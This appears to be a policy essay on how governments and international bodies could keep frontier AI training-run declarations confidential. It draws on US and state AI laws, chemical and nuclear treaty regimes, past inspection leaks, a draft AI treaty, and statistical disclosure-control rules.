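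The Defense Production Act offered strong protection. If a company asked for confidential treatment, officials could not publish its information unless the president found that secrecy harmed national defence. Anyone who wilfully broke this rule could go to prison for up to a year. Even so, the department acknowledged that the information would be extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. One office would have held every leading American developer's plans for the next half-year, and foreign intelligence services would have badly wanted to read them.

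Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finished the rule. There is therefore no record of how well an American agency would have protected a series of training-run declarations.

### California and New York

The main state law that followed, California's SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. The paper notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

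SB 53 requires developers to report on new models when they release them, rather than when they train them. It doesn't require them to declare compute, training dates or the location of their chips. The reports are public, but a developer may redact them to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

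A redaction can itself be informative. If a company removed two pages from the biology chapter of a safety report and cited national security, a rival would have reason to suspect that the model was unusually capable in biology.

If a company published a report for one model but not another, competitors could infer which one exceeded the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic avoids this by publishing system cards for both small and large models, even though most of its 2026 models fell below the threshold. Other developers could hide which of their runs were largest in the same way, though this would take some extra paperwork.

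Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. These documents are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain them with an ordinary request. The office may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 it must also publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. Only a few companies are large enough for the stricter rules to apply, so readers may be able to guess which one had a particular incident.

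Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline helps officials respond but leaves developers less time to work out which details are sensitive. Neither law requires advance notice of training.

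Confidentiality rules for documents also give only partial protection, because the people who understand frontier AI often change jobs. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the paper's advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them misused information. But an official who reads several companies' reports and then joins a competitor still knows what the reports said, even without taking any files.

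### An unpublished federal process

The federal government returned to the subject in 2026 by testing models. In May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and a spokesperson said existing arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary process" in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that later that month OpenAI's executives said no such framework existed yet, although the White House was already asking the company to stagger a release.

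By August, officials were finalising a review that would cover only closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, but it was unclear whether they would ever publish the details (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

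An agency that tests a finished model learns its capabilities directly, so it has less need for the compute figure. But the date a company hands over the model is as sensitive as the end date on the invented form. A competitor that learned of the handover and knew about the 30-day period could predict the launch to within a few weeks.

Secrecy about the framework may protect the government's testing plans, but it also keeps outsiders from checking how well the process protects companies. They can't tell how long agencies keep test results, which contractors can read them or what happens after a leak. The government may have told the companies more in private, though Conner's question about access suggests that this wasn't clear even to a specialist.

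Federal reporting requirements may soon expand. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Later that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies also disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

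That proposal would cover some of the information developers guard most closely, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed. A government may have a strong reason to want this information, because compute is becoming a weaker guide to progress. But a competitor could use a detailed description of automated research to improve its own, so leaking one would do more damage than leaking a compute figure like 7.8 × 10^26.

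### After a leak

The law can punish a person who leaks a declaration, but competitors who have seen it will still know what it says. In the United States, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. EU officials have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave office, and a company can sue the Union for damage that its institutions cause.

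A lawsuit would be difficult to win. Suppose a competitor brought its launch forward to June after someone leaked the invented form. The developer that filed the form would have to show where the leak came from, that the competitor relied on it and how many sales it cost. The competitor could answer that it had relied on satellite images, chip orders and rumours. Even when nobody disputes the evidence, it is hard to estimate how much a leak adds to what a competitor could learn from other sources.

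In 2016 hackers broke into the system through which companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They stole unpublished company results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. An agency that held the dates of major training runs would have similarly valuable information while the runs remained secret. The traders needed the results only hours or days before publication, whereas the information in the invented form would stay useful for months.

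Governments also have trouble keeping their own AI discussions private. In September 2026, a senior American official and another person told Politico about a request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg. These disclosures revealed a policy rather than a company's filing, but some of the same people might handle declarations.

### Sharing with allies and rivals

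The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked the two companies not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The institute tests leading models before release by voluntary agreement with their developers. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and said it was working with the government to widen access to other American and foreign partners.

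Officials wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. That is reasonable for a model that can find unknown software flaws. But the senior official who spoke to Politico gave a second reason, "Because they're American companies", which would apply to a harmless model too.

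The administration reversed its position within weeks. According to The Straits Times, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. Two days later Conner still listed foreign sharing as an open question, and outsiders cannot tell how firm the new permission is without the framework's text.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes two tests for deciding which useful information the British and American AI institutes should share with an international network of similar bodies. The first is whether the information is sensitive or proprietary. The second is whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. Under this proposal, the institutes should share the information if both answers are no. If either answer is yes, they should withhold it from the network, though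 they might still give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases depend on each country's priorities.

| Thurnherr's recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share | Testing standards, definitions of AI incidents, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Capability forecasts, detailed test methods, results of pre-release tests once the model is out |
| Withhold from the network | Results before release, access to unreleased models, proprietary details of development |

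Thurnherr's examples don't include training-run declarations. Before the model's release, the invented form would probably belong in the last row, since it contains proprietary plans. After release, much of it might move to the middle row, as test results do. Thurnherr favors withholding results before release partly because both institutes depended on companies' goodwill, and a company whose results reached competitors might stop cooperating. The AI Office has less reason to worry about this, because it can fine a company that refuses to cooperate.

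Article 78 of the EU's AI Act already lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, if they have an arrangement that adequately protects confidentiality. The developer doesn't have to consent, and the article doesn't limit the exchange to allies. An American company's documents could therefore lawfully reach a third government through the EU. After the dispute over Britain, Washington could plausibly object, perhaps with the same argument about American companies.

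Thurnherr's scheme suggests that the talks between the United States and China should start with incident definitions, which the two governments had still not published in November. Each side could share its definitions without revealing anything about a particular model. Testing standards, which Bessent wanted to discuss, would also be fairly safe to share, but detailed test methods would not, because they can show how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model.

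The British episode is limited evidence of what Washington would tell Beijing. Britain wanted access to working models that could help an attacker, whereas a declaration contains only five facts. The United States also granted Britain access after a brief delay. Still, an administration that hesitated to let a close ally test a nearly finished model seems unlikely to give a rival several months' notice of the next one, at least without something valuable in return.

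Domestic confidentiality law does little to protect information reported to a rival. It is designed to stop a trusted recipient from passing information on, but a rival can keep the figures confidential and still use them to plan its next training run.

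## How have international bodies protected what states declare?

Governments designed two older declaration systems for recipients who may also be rivals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states routinely receive each other's declarations and must keep them secret. Under nuclear safeguards, which are checks meant to catch countries diverting nuclear material to weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead keeps most of the declared detail inside its secretariat.

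### Chemical declarations go to every member

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its members to declare any chemical weapons they hold and the factories that make or use certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, collects the declarations and sends inspectors. Many of the factories belong to companies with trade secrets, so the negotiators added the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* to the treaty.

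The annex first limits the OPCW to requiring the minimum information it needs, which it must specify as precisely as possible. Inspectors may not record unrelated information they happen to notice while checking compliance. Under an AI treaty that capped training runs at 10^27 FLOP, a secretariat that followed this principle could ask only whether the invented run stayed below the cap and, if it needed to inspect the site, which region the site was in.

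The OPCW has to give all members the data they need to be sure that the others are complying, including each state's initial and annual declarations. The detailed policy, OPCW (2017), treats this as an "unquestionable need to know". A state can't stop the OPCW from passing its declaration to the other members, even by marking it as secret.

The declaring state does choose how carefully everyone must handle the document. There are three levels.

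| Level | What a leak could do | Typical contents, besides declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm the convention, a state or a company | General reports on inspections; routine letters |
| Protected | Cause substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes; inspection plans and reports |
| Highly protected | Cause serious damage | Chemical samples; site plans; lists of customers and the quantities they bought |

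A state can classify its declaration at any of the three levels, depending on how sensitive it considers the contents. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date, and nobody can lower it without the state's written consent. A government that filed the invented form could therefore set the classification to end when the model launches. Even then, the OPCW's rules would bar the secretariat from publishing the form without the government's agreement.

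Each job description in the secretariat states which confidential information the employee needs, and nobody gets access to a file because of their rank. Access to highly protected files requires written permission case by case. The secretariat records every time an employee opens a file. As far as possible, it stores the data in a form that doesn't directly identify the factory.

Photographs and site plans that inspectors need only during a visit can stay locked up at the factory instead of going to The Hague. The policy also covers dust on inspectors' clothes, which could reveal what a factory makes, so inspectors may have to change before they leave. The equivalent precaution at a data centre would be to make inspectors leave their laptops outside and use the site's computers.

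Every OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The general duty not to disclose confidential information has no end date. The OPCW must also tell a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. The state can use that time to raise concerns, although the annex doesn't mention a right to veto the clearance.

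A 30-day wait would be slow for AI. Suppose the secretariat gave notice about a new analyst on 1 February, the day the company filed the invented form. The analyst couldn't open the form until 3 March, two days after training began. An AI secretariat that used this rule would need enough cleared staff before any declaration arrived.

In 2008 the OPCW still preferred to receive confidential documents on paper. Its handbook for national officials, OPCW (2008), told them to make an appointment and hand the documents over at headquarters in front of two employees. It advised against email, post, couriers and ordinary fax. Each member state received one copy of confidential papers prepared for meetings, and staff weren't allowed to make more. The convention now has 193 members, so even with one copy each, a document could still leak from 193 places.

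A government that receives a declaration must protect it at least as well as its own comparable secrets. On request, it must explain how it handled the document and name the people who saw it. It may use the information only to exercise its rights and carry out its duties under the convention, which is a stricter limit than most domestic confidentiality law imposes.

The rule is hard to enforce because nobody can observe how a planner uses a number. If a rival ministry learned that the invented run would end on 29 May and quietly told its laboratories to be ready by June, other governments would see a launch in June but couldn't prove that the ministry had broken the rule. A register of readers would help an investigator find the source of a newspaper story, but it wouldn't show what the readers had done with the date.

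### What happens after a breach

The OPCW counts any unauthorised disclosure as a breach of confidentiality, whether or not it was intentional or did harm. If a state alleges a breach, or if there are good reasons to suspect one, the director-general has to open an investigation.

The director-general first decides whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a full inquiry. If it is, and the breach affects a state's interests, the director-general informs the Executive Council, a committee of member states. A suspected employee may lose access to files or be barred from working until the inquiry ends. If the inquiry has no result after three months, the director-general should send the parties a progress report. The final report comes in two versions, a full one for the people and governments directly involved and one with the secrets removed for any member that asks.

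The penalties depend on who was responsible:

- The OPCW can discipline current employees under its staff rules.
- It can bar former employees from working there again or take away some of their benefits.
- In a serious case, the director-general can waive the immunity that normally protects international officials, so that a national court can try them.
- If a government appears to be responsible, it has to cooperate and take legal action at home, and the director-general can bring the case to the Executive Council.

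A state that isn't satisfied can ask for a hearing by the Confidentiality Commission. Governments nominate its 20 members, four from each of five regions, but the members serve as individuals. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it reports the facts and recommends what to do next. Its recommendations are normally not binding, and it can make a binding decision only when two states agree to that beforehand.

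The annex also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. If an employee of a similar AI body sold the invented form to a competitor, the employee could lose their job and perhaps go to prison, but whoever filed it could not claim damages from the body. In the EU, a company can at least sue the Union.

The OPCW has had to use these procedures. In 2018 it investigated a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, and the following year someone published an internal engineering assessment that contradicted the official report. In February 2020 an OPCW investigation found that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. By then Russia and Syria had used the assessment to attack the report's conclusions. The OPCW replied that the two men hadn't seen all the evidence. Outsiders hadn't seen it either, because it was confidential, and this made the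 report harder for the OPCW to defend.

Foreign intelligence services have also targeted the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside its headquarters, with equipment in their car for breaking into wireless networks. Russia denied that they were spying. Rules for employees and member governments don't stop an attack like that.

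### Nuclear declarations stay with the agency

The nuclear system is about as widely accepted as the chemical one. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Most of these agreements follow a model text from the early 1970s.

Under the IAEA model, states have to provide only the minimum information, and the agency may not pass what it learns to any other state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It can give specific information to employees who need it and to its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, but only as far as the agency's work requires. It can also publish summaries about nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

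A state can ask the agency to examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises, without taking a copy. It can also reject individual inspectors, in which case the agency proposes someone else. If the state refuses so often that it obstructs inspections, the Board considers the matter.

Other countries mostly receive conclusions. The agency calculates how much nuclear material is unaccounted for in each part of a country's nuclear industry, and how accurate that figure is. An AI agency that worked this way would check all five fields on the invented form and tell other governments only whether the run had followed the rule.

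Those governments would want to know how it had checked. The IAEA compares declarations with inspection results, laboratory samples, satellite images and trade data, and it has started to use AI because there is so much material. In 2025 it reported that its safeguards department had introduced a chatbot based on a language model that runs offline, on the agency's own premises. An AI secretariat would need this arrangement even more, because analysing declarations with a commercial model over the internet might mean sending them to one of the declarers' competitors.

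The Board exception weakens confidentiality for the states that other governments suspect. The Board has little to discuss about a country with a clean record, but when the agency has doubts about a country, the Board needs details to judge them, so more people see that country's file.

### Spying through inspections in Iraq

The clearest case of a government misusing an inspection body involved UNSCOM, a special commission. The UN Security Council set it up after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts. They also supplied intelligence, which it needed because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents.

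By the mid-1990s UNSCOM was intercepting the radio traffic of the Iraqi security units that organised concealment from its inspectors. The same units protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the operation for its own purposes. In March the *Washington Post* reported that, without UNSCOM's knowledge, American technicians had hidden equipment in its remote monitoring system to intercept Iraqi military communications.

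Much of the detail came from unnamed American officials, but later testimony supports the general charge. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections to collect intelligence outside the commission's task, including on Saddam's movements. His successor, Richard Butler, denied knowingly allowing any spying for a single country. So the misuse of the commission is well established, but it is less clear how much its leaders knew.

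Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in 1998, for several reasons, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. The reports of spying did not cause this breakdown, but the spying helped make UNSCOM's return impossible. A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Iraq didn't let inspectors back in until November 2002.

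The spies in this case used the inspectors' access and equipment to steal information that wasn't on any declaration form. A system in which companies only file declarations wouldn't carry this risk, but a treaty that put monitoring devices in data centres would. A declarer would reasonably want to know who had built the devices and whether they recorded more than the treaty required.

### Leaks and accusations in the Iranian case

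On 2 December 2020 Iran told the IAEA in a confidential letter that it planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant. The agency passed this to member states in a confidential report. Two days later Reuters published details of the report, according to Financial Tribune's *IAEA Slammed for Breach of Confidentiality*. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the media had the report before the Board's members could find it, as the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2020) also reported.

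Nobody disputes that this leak happened, but there is no public proof of who was responsible. Any government that received the report could have given it to a journalist, and so could an agency employee.

Two months later Gharibabadi sent the agency a 20-page letter, which it circulated at Iran's request as the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). In the letter, Iran alleges two decades of leaks. According to Iran, more than 1,000 people can open the Board's reports on an internal website, including some who have left their country's mission in Vienna but still have active accounts. Iran also accuses former agency officials of revealing secrets. The agency published these claims without confirming them.

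Several of the complaints are about the agency's official practice rather than leaks. Iran argues that the Board may not publish reports without Iran's consent. It also objects that the reports give quantities of nuclear material in grams, when its agreement allows the agency to publish only summaries in larger units. An AI developer would have a similar objection if it had agreed to publish "above 10^26" and a report then gave the figure as 7.8 × 10^26. But the rule lets the agency give the Board as much information as its work requires and doesn't specify an amount, so Iran and the Board can interpret it differently. In 2025 Board members supported a text stressing the need for objective, technical information about Iran (IAEA, 2025).

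Iran made 13 requests, including limiting the reports to Board members and setting up a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's. Such a commission might have heard Iran's complaint, but it would have struggled to identify the source of the Natanz story if over 1,000 people really could read the report.

The proven leak did limited damage to inspections. Iran reduced the agency's access in February 2021, but it did so under a law meant to pressure the United States into lifting sanctions. IRNA's *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021) reports that in October a spokesman for Iran's nuclear organisation said it would reconsider how it dealt with the agency if the disclosures continued, but that work under the safeguards agreement would go on anyway.

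Much more serious accusations followed in June 2025, when Iranian media published what they called captured Israeli documents and claimed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel later killed. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed more scientists. Iranian officials then accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the way for the attack with a critical report.

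Grossi answered that nobody could believe a report had caused the war, and that this one contained little new information. He also said that the agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. In late May, the agency had itself reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, but Iran denied doing so.

No independent investigation appears to have confirmed the claim about the scientists' names. The claim that the report served as a pretext doesn't involve a leak, since the agency is supposed to report to its Board. Governments on the Board sided with the agency, and a November resolution praised its "professional, independent and impartial efforts" (IAEA, 2025), but this was a political statement, not the result of an inquiry.

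Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation less than two weeks after the first Israeli strikes, and the agency's inspectors left the country in early July. In its November text, the Board complained that Iran had failed for five months to provide information about its enriched uranium and its nuclear sites. The agency lost far more access amid an unproven accusation than it had amid the undisputed leak of 2020. The bombing was probably the main reason, and it would have made Iran reluctant to say where its uranium was even if Iran had trusted the agency completely.

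In a 2005 letter that Gharibabadi quotes, Iran had already asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attacks on its nuclear facilities when it handled Iranian information. A state that declared an AI training run could similarly fear that disclosing the region and end date would help an attacker. If someone then sabotaged the data centre, the state would probably blame the secretariat, which would find it very hard to prove that it had not leaked the information.

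### Secrecy in a draft AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt superintelligence development, has drafted a treaty with its own version of these rules. The text is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders.

*Article IV* of *If Anyone Builds It* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so the invented run would be 780 times the limit. Governments would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new international agency before developers could carry them out. The agency would have 30 days to object and could extend that deadline. It could also ask for copies of the model during training.

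The reports would contain much more than the five fields on the invented form. Each would include all the training code and an estimate of total compute, and the agency's staff would have supervised access to all the training data. The permitted runs are small, but a competitor could still learn from the code how to train more efficiently.

The agency would share information about a declared run only if it decided that the run violated the treaty. It would then have to give every member enough information to judge the violation for itself. Other states could therefore check an accusation, but they would have to trust the agency if it found that a run was legal.

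Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival's declared run breaks the rules, and the agency then examines the run and finds nothing wrong. If the agency never accuses an honest state, how much the government still suspects the rival depends on how likely it thinks the agency was to catch a real violation.

| Chance that the agency would catch a violation | Suspicion before the finding | Suspicion after the finding |
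|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.1% |

The first column has to include doubts about the agency's honesty as well as its skill. A government that suspects that its rival has agents in the secretariat would put itself in the bottom row, where the finding changes almost nothing. Some governments would start in that row because of what happened in Iraq.

Sharing declarations with every member, as the OPCW does, would help only governments that could check them against other evidence. The United States and China could compare a large declared run with satellite images and intelligence. A small state without such sources would have to trust the agency whether or not it saw the declaration. Wide sharing would therefore reassure the big powers most, and they are also the recipients a declarer has most reason to worry about.

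Even the big powers would have trouble checking the runs that the draft permits. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take less than 12 days on 1,000 of the chips used in the invented run. Those chips would need about 2 megawatts, well below the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites can find most data centres. Nobody could confirm from orbit that such a run had stayed within its limit, so other states would depend on the agency's monitoring of the chips.

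The draft gives the main rivals other ways to reassure themselves. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's report on the proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose putting the United States and China on the treaty's executive council from the start and supporting their independent efforts to verify compliance. They list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the drawbacks of verification, but argue that these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid a race to superintelligence.

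*Article X*, from If Anyone Builds It, would forbid states to interfere with each other's intelligence gathering about compliance or to hide their activities from it. If credible information pointed to a secret project and a majority of the executive council agreed, the agency could inspect the site at 24 hours' notice. If the council had only two members, both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors, who could report only what was relevant to the treaty.

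Joint approval of inspectors, which the draft requires only for these special inspections, could also make ordinary findings more credible. An American and a Chinese official, each accepted by both governments, could read every declared run's file at the agency without taking notes away. Each government would then have someone it trusted to confirm a finding of compliance. The official from the rival country would still remember the important figures, so this compromise protects details that are hard to memorise, such as training code, better than it protects a launch date.

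Three provisions of the draft could expose secrets in other ways. First, Article IV does not give an accused state a hearing before the agency discloses evidence of a violation. If the agency made a mistake, it could reveal an honest developer's information to every member. The agency would do less harm if it disclosed only what other states needed to check the accusation. For example, evidence of the total compute might be enough to show that a run was too large, so the agency would not need to disclose the code.

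Article XIII of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* lets the agency share detailed information with governments or the public if its director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. This would allow a quick warning about a dangerous model, but the whole treaty exists to reduce the chance of extinction, so the exception could cover almost anything. By contrast, the OPCW's secretariat can't release confidential information outside the organisation without the consent of the state concerned or a decision by the member states.

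Third, Article X would protect employees and officials who report violations in good faith, whether to the agency or to any member government. It would void any contract terms that forbid such reports and offer the people who make them asylum. This would be valuable in a closed state, where outsiders have few other ways to discover a false declaration. But it would also let an engineer who believed an employer was cheating legally give a rival government details of a training run, and the rival would still have those details if the engineer was wrong.

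### When a few companies hold the secrets

The OPCW can protect data by storing it without the factory's name because the convention covers thousands of factories. But only a handful of companies carry out the largest AI training runs. If the invented form leaked with the name removed, a competitor could probably guess the declarer in minutes from "7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, US Midwest, 1 March".

The companies would also have little say in how an international body treated their secrets. At the OPCW, states choose the classification, lodge complaints and bring disputes to the commission. During a breach inquiry, the director-general may consult company representatives, but only those a state has nominated. A government might give a company's declaration a lower classification than the company wanted, or decline to complain about a leak because it was negotiating something more important with the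 country responsible.

American nuclear companies have somewhat more protection under domestic rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets civilian nuclear companies ask the government not to physically send sensitive information to the IAEA. The commission weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA. If it grants the request, inspectors can examine the information in the United States. An AI law could let developers make the same request for training code, which inspectors could read on the developer's own machines.

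A body that receives AI declarations would find staffing harder than the OPCW does, because AI specialists change jobs often. The OPCW notifies a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see its confidential information, and the state mainly wants to know the employee's nationality and record. An AI developer would care more about whether a new analyst had worked for its closest competitor, so the body would have to notify the company too. Barring analysts from joining another developer for a year or two after they leave might protect the company better than a five-year promise of secrecy.

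Compensating a company for a leak would be even harder, because no international secretariat has a budget that could cover serious damage to a leading AI developer. It would therefore be hard to write an AI treaty without an exemption from liability like the OPCW's. But the company would then bear the loss from a leak, while its government enjoyed the security the treaty provided. Governments could agree to compensate their own companies instead.

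Having so few declarers would also make some protections easier. The OPCW negotiates separate agreements for individual factories, which settle in advance what inspectors may see, what they may copy and which papers stay on the site. An AI body could negotiate one with every frontier developer, tailored to protect that company's most valuable secrets. It would need only a small staff to read the declarations, so few people could be responsible if a figure leaked.

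## Does publishing totals, or publishing late, protect the declarer?

Few companies train the largest models, so publishing their combined total does very little to protect each one. Ranges work better when their boundaries match the thresholds in the rule that readers want to check. Publishing late can keep a launch date secret, but a figure published after the run can't serve as a warning.

### When a total is unsafe

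Statistical offices publish totals for whole industries without revealing any one company's figures, and they have developed tests for when a total is safe to publish. European statisticians describe these tests in the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, updated in 2025). Ireland's Central Statistics Office has its own guide, *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* (Linehan and Dineen).

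The simplest test is a minimum count, under which an office withholds a figure if too few companies contributed to it. Five is a common minimum in business statistics. Linehan and Dineen illustrate the danger with an invented Irish uranium industry of two companies, whose combined sales the office publishes as €100 million. The smaller company knows that it sold €5 million worth, so it can work out that its competitor sold €95 million, which an outsider who sees only the total can't do. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* calls a contributor that uses its own figure this way an "internal attacker".

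A combined total for two AI developers would therefore hide each developer's figure from journalists but not from the other developer. The same is true of a joint total for the United States and China, if each government knows its own companies' figures.

When three developers report their training compute for a year, subtraction no longer gives an exact answer, but it can come close.

| Company | Compute (10^26 FLOP) |
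|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 0.5 |
| Published total | 7.5 |

Company B subtracts its own 3 from the total of 7.5 and gets 4.5, an estimate of Company A's compute that is only 12.5% too high. Company A does the same for B and gets 3.5, which is 16.7% too high. Company C learns only that the other two used 7 between them.

The p% rule turns B's calculation into a test. A total is unsafe if

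total − largest − second largest < p% of the largest

In the example, the left side is 0.5, or 12.5% of A's figure, so the total fails if the office sets p at 15 and passes if it sets p at 10. The rule focuses on the second-largest contributor because that contributor can best estimate the largest contributor's figure.

Some offices instead use a dominance rule, which withholds a total if, for example, the two largest contributors account for more than 80% of it. A and B account for 93%, so the total fails this test too. But the two rules can give different results. If two companies had 41% each and several small ones shared the other 18%, the total would fail the dominance rule but pass the p% rule, because either large company would overestimate the other's figure by 44% if it subtracted its own from the total. The p% rule more closely measures what matters to a declarer, which is how accurately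 a competitor can estimate its figure.

Both rules assume that B knows nothing about C. In AI, B might know a lot about C, because some developers rent chips from companies that train models of their own. If C rents from B, B may know C's figure to within 20%. B could then place A's compute between 3.9 and 4.1, a narrower range than the margin of error assumed earlier for the declaration itself.

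### Recovering what the office removed

Withholding an unsafe figure doesn't help if readers can calculate it from the rest of the table. Linehan and Dineen imagine a table of 500 very rich people in Ireland, of whom 499 are Irish and one is from fictional Ruritania. If the office removes only the Ruritanian figure, readers can recover it by subtracting 499 from 500. The office therefore has to remove the Irish figure too, although it is harmless on its own.

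An international secretariat would have the same trouble with a table of training compute by country. If only the United States and China had declared runs, and the secretariat published the world and American totals, readers could find China's total by subtraction. To hide it, the secretariat would have to withhold the American total too, but most readers would want to compare the two countries.

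Successive totals cause a similar leak, even when each total is safe by itself. Suppose the secretariat publishes a running total of all completed declared runs, and only the invented run finishes between April and June 2027.

| Date | Runs included (10^26 FLOP) | Total | Left after removing the two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | 4, 3, 3, 2.5, 2.5 | 15 | 8, or 200% of the largest |
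| 30 June 2027 | 4, 3, 3, 2.5, 2.5, 7.8 | 22.8 | 11, or 141% of the largest |

Both totals easily pass the p% rule, but subtracting one from the other gives 7.8, the exact figure the company declared. Satellite images or a product launch might then be enough to identify the company.

To prevent this, the secretariat would have to apply its rules to the difference between any two totals as well as to each total. With a minimum count of five, it couldn't publish a new total until five companies had each finished a new run, so the slowest of them would delay everyone's data. Publishing a total for the latest twelve months wouldn't solve the problem, because readers who had worked out the old run that dropped off could correct for it. California's anonymised incident reports will cover a similarly small group of companies.

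Publishing only totals also limits what readers can check, because they can compare a total only with a rule about totals. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP per run, a total of 1.2 × 10^27 for two runs might mean two legal runs of 6 × 10^26 each, or one run of 1.1 × 10^27 that broke the rule and another of 10^26.

### Ranges

Readers can tell from a range alone whether a declarer complied with a rule if the rule's threshold lies at the edge of the range. If the company on the invented form reported "10^26 to 10^27", other governments would know that it had kept within a cap of 10^27. They couldn't tell from a range of 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27.

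The first of these ranges also reveals little to a well-informed competitor. In the earlier calculation, a competitor that could already estimate the compute to within a factor of 3 gained 3.5 bits from the form. The range would rule out only values above 10^27 FLOP, a gain of about 0.7 bits. A less informed competitor would gain more but would still be uncertain by a factor of 10.

Competitors learn more when a figure crosses the edge between two ranges. If a company reported the lower range in March and the higher one in June, and competitors had other reasons to think that its runs were growing slowly, they could infer that both runs were close to the edge, 10^27. A company could avoid this by keeping each run just below the edge. A regulator would welcome that if the edge was a safety threshold, but if the edge was only there to make the form tidy, it would distort training plans for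 no benefit.

In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of its Claude models that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which in effect gave a range with no lower end. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the limit included reinforcement learning and other late training. Readers immediately tried to work out which models were the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 fell below the limit, but that Opus 5.5 probably didn't. Listing each model with its own range would have revealed more about the large models, but it would have prevented wrong guesses about the small ones.

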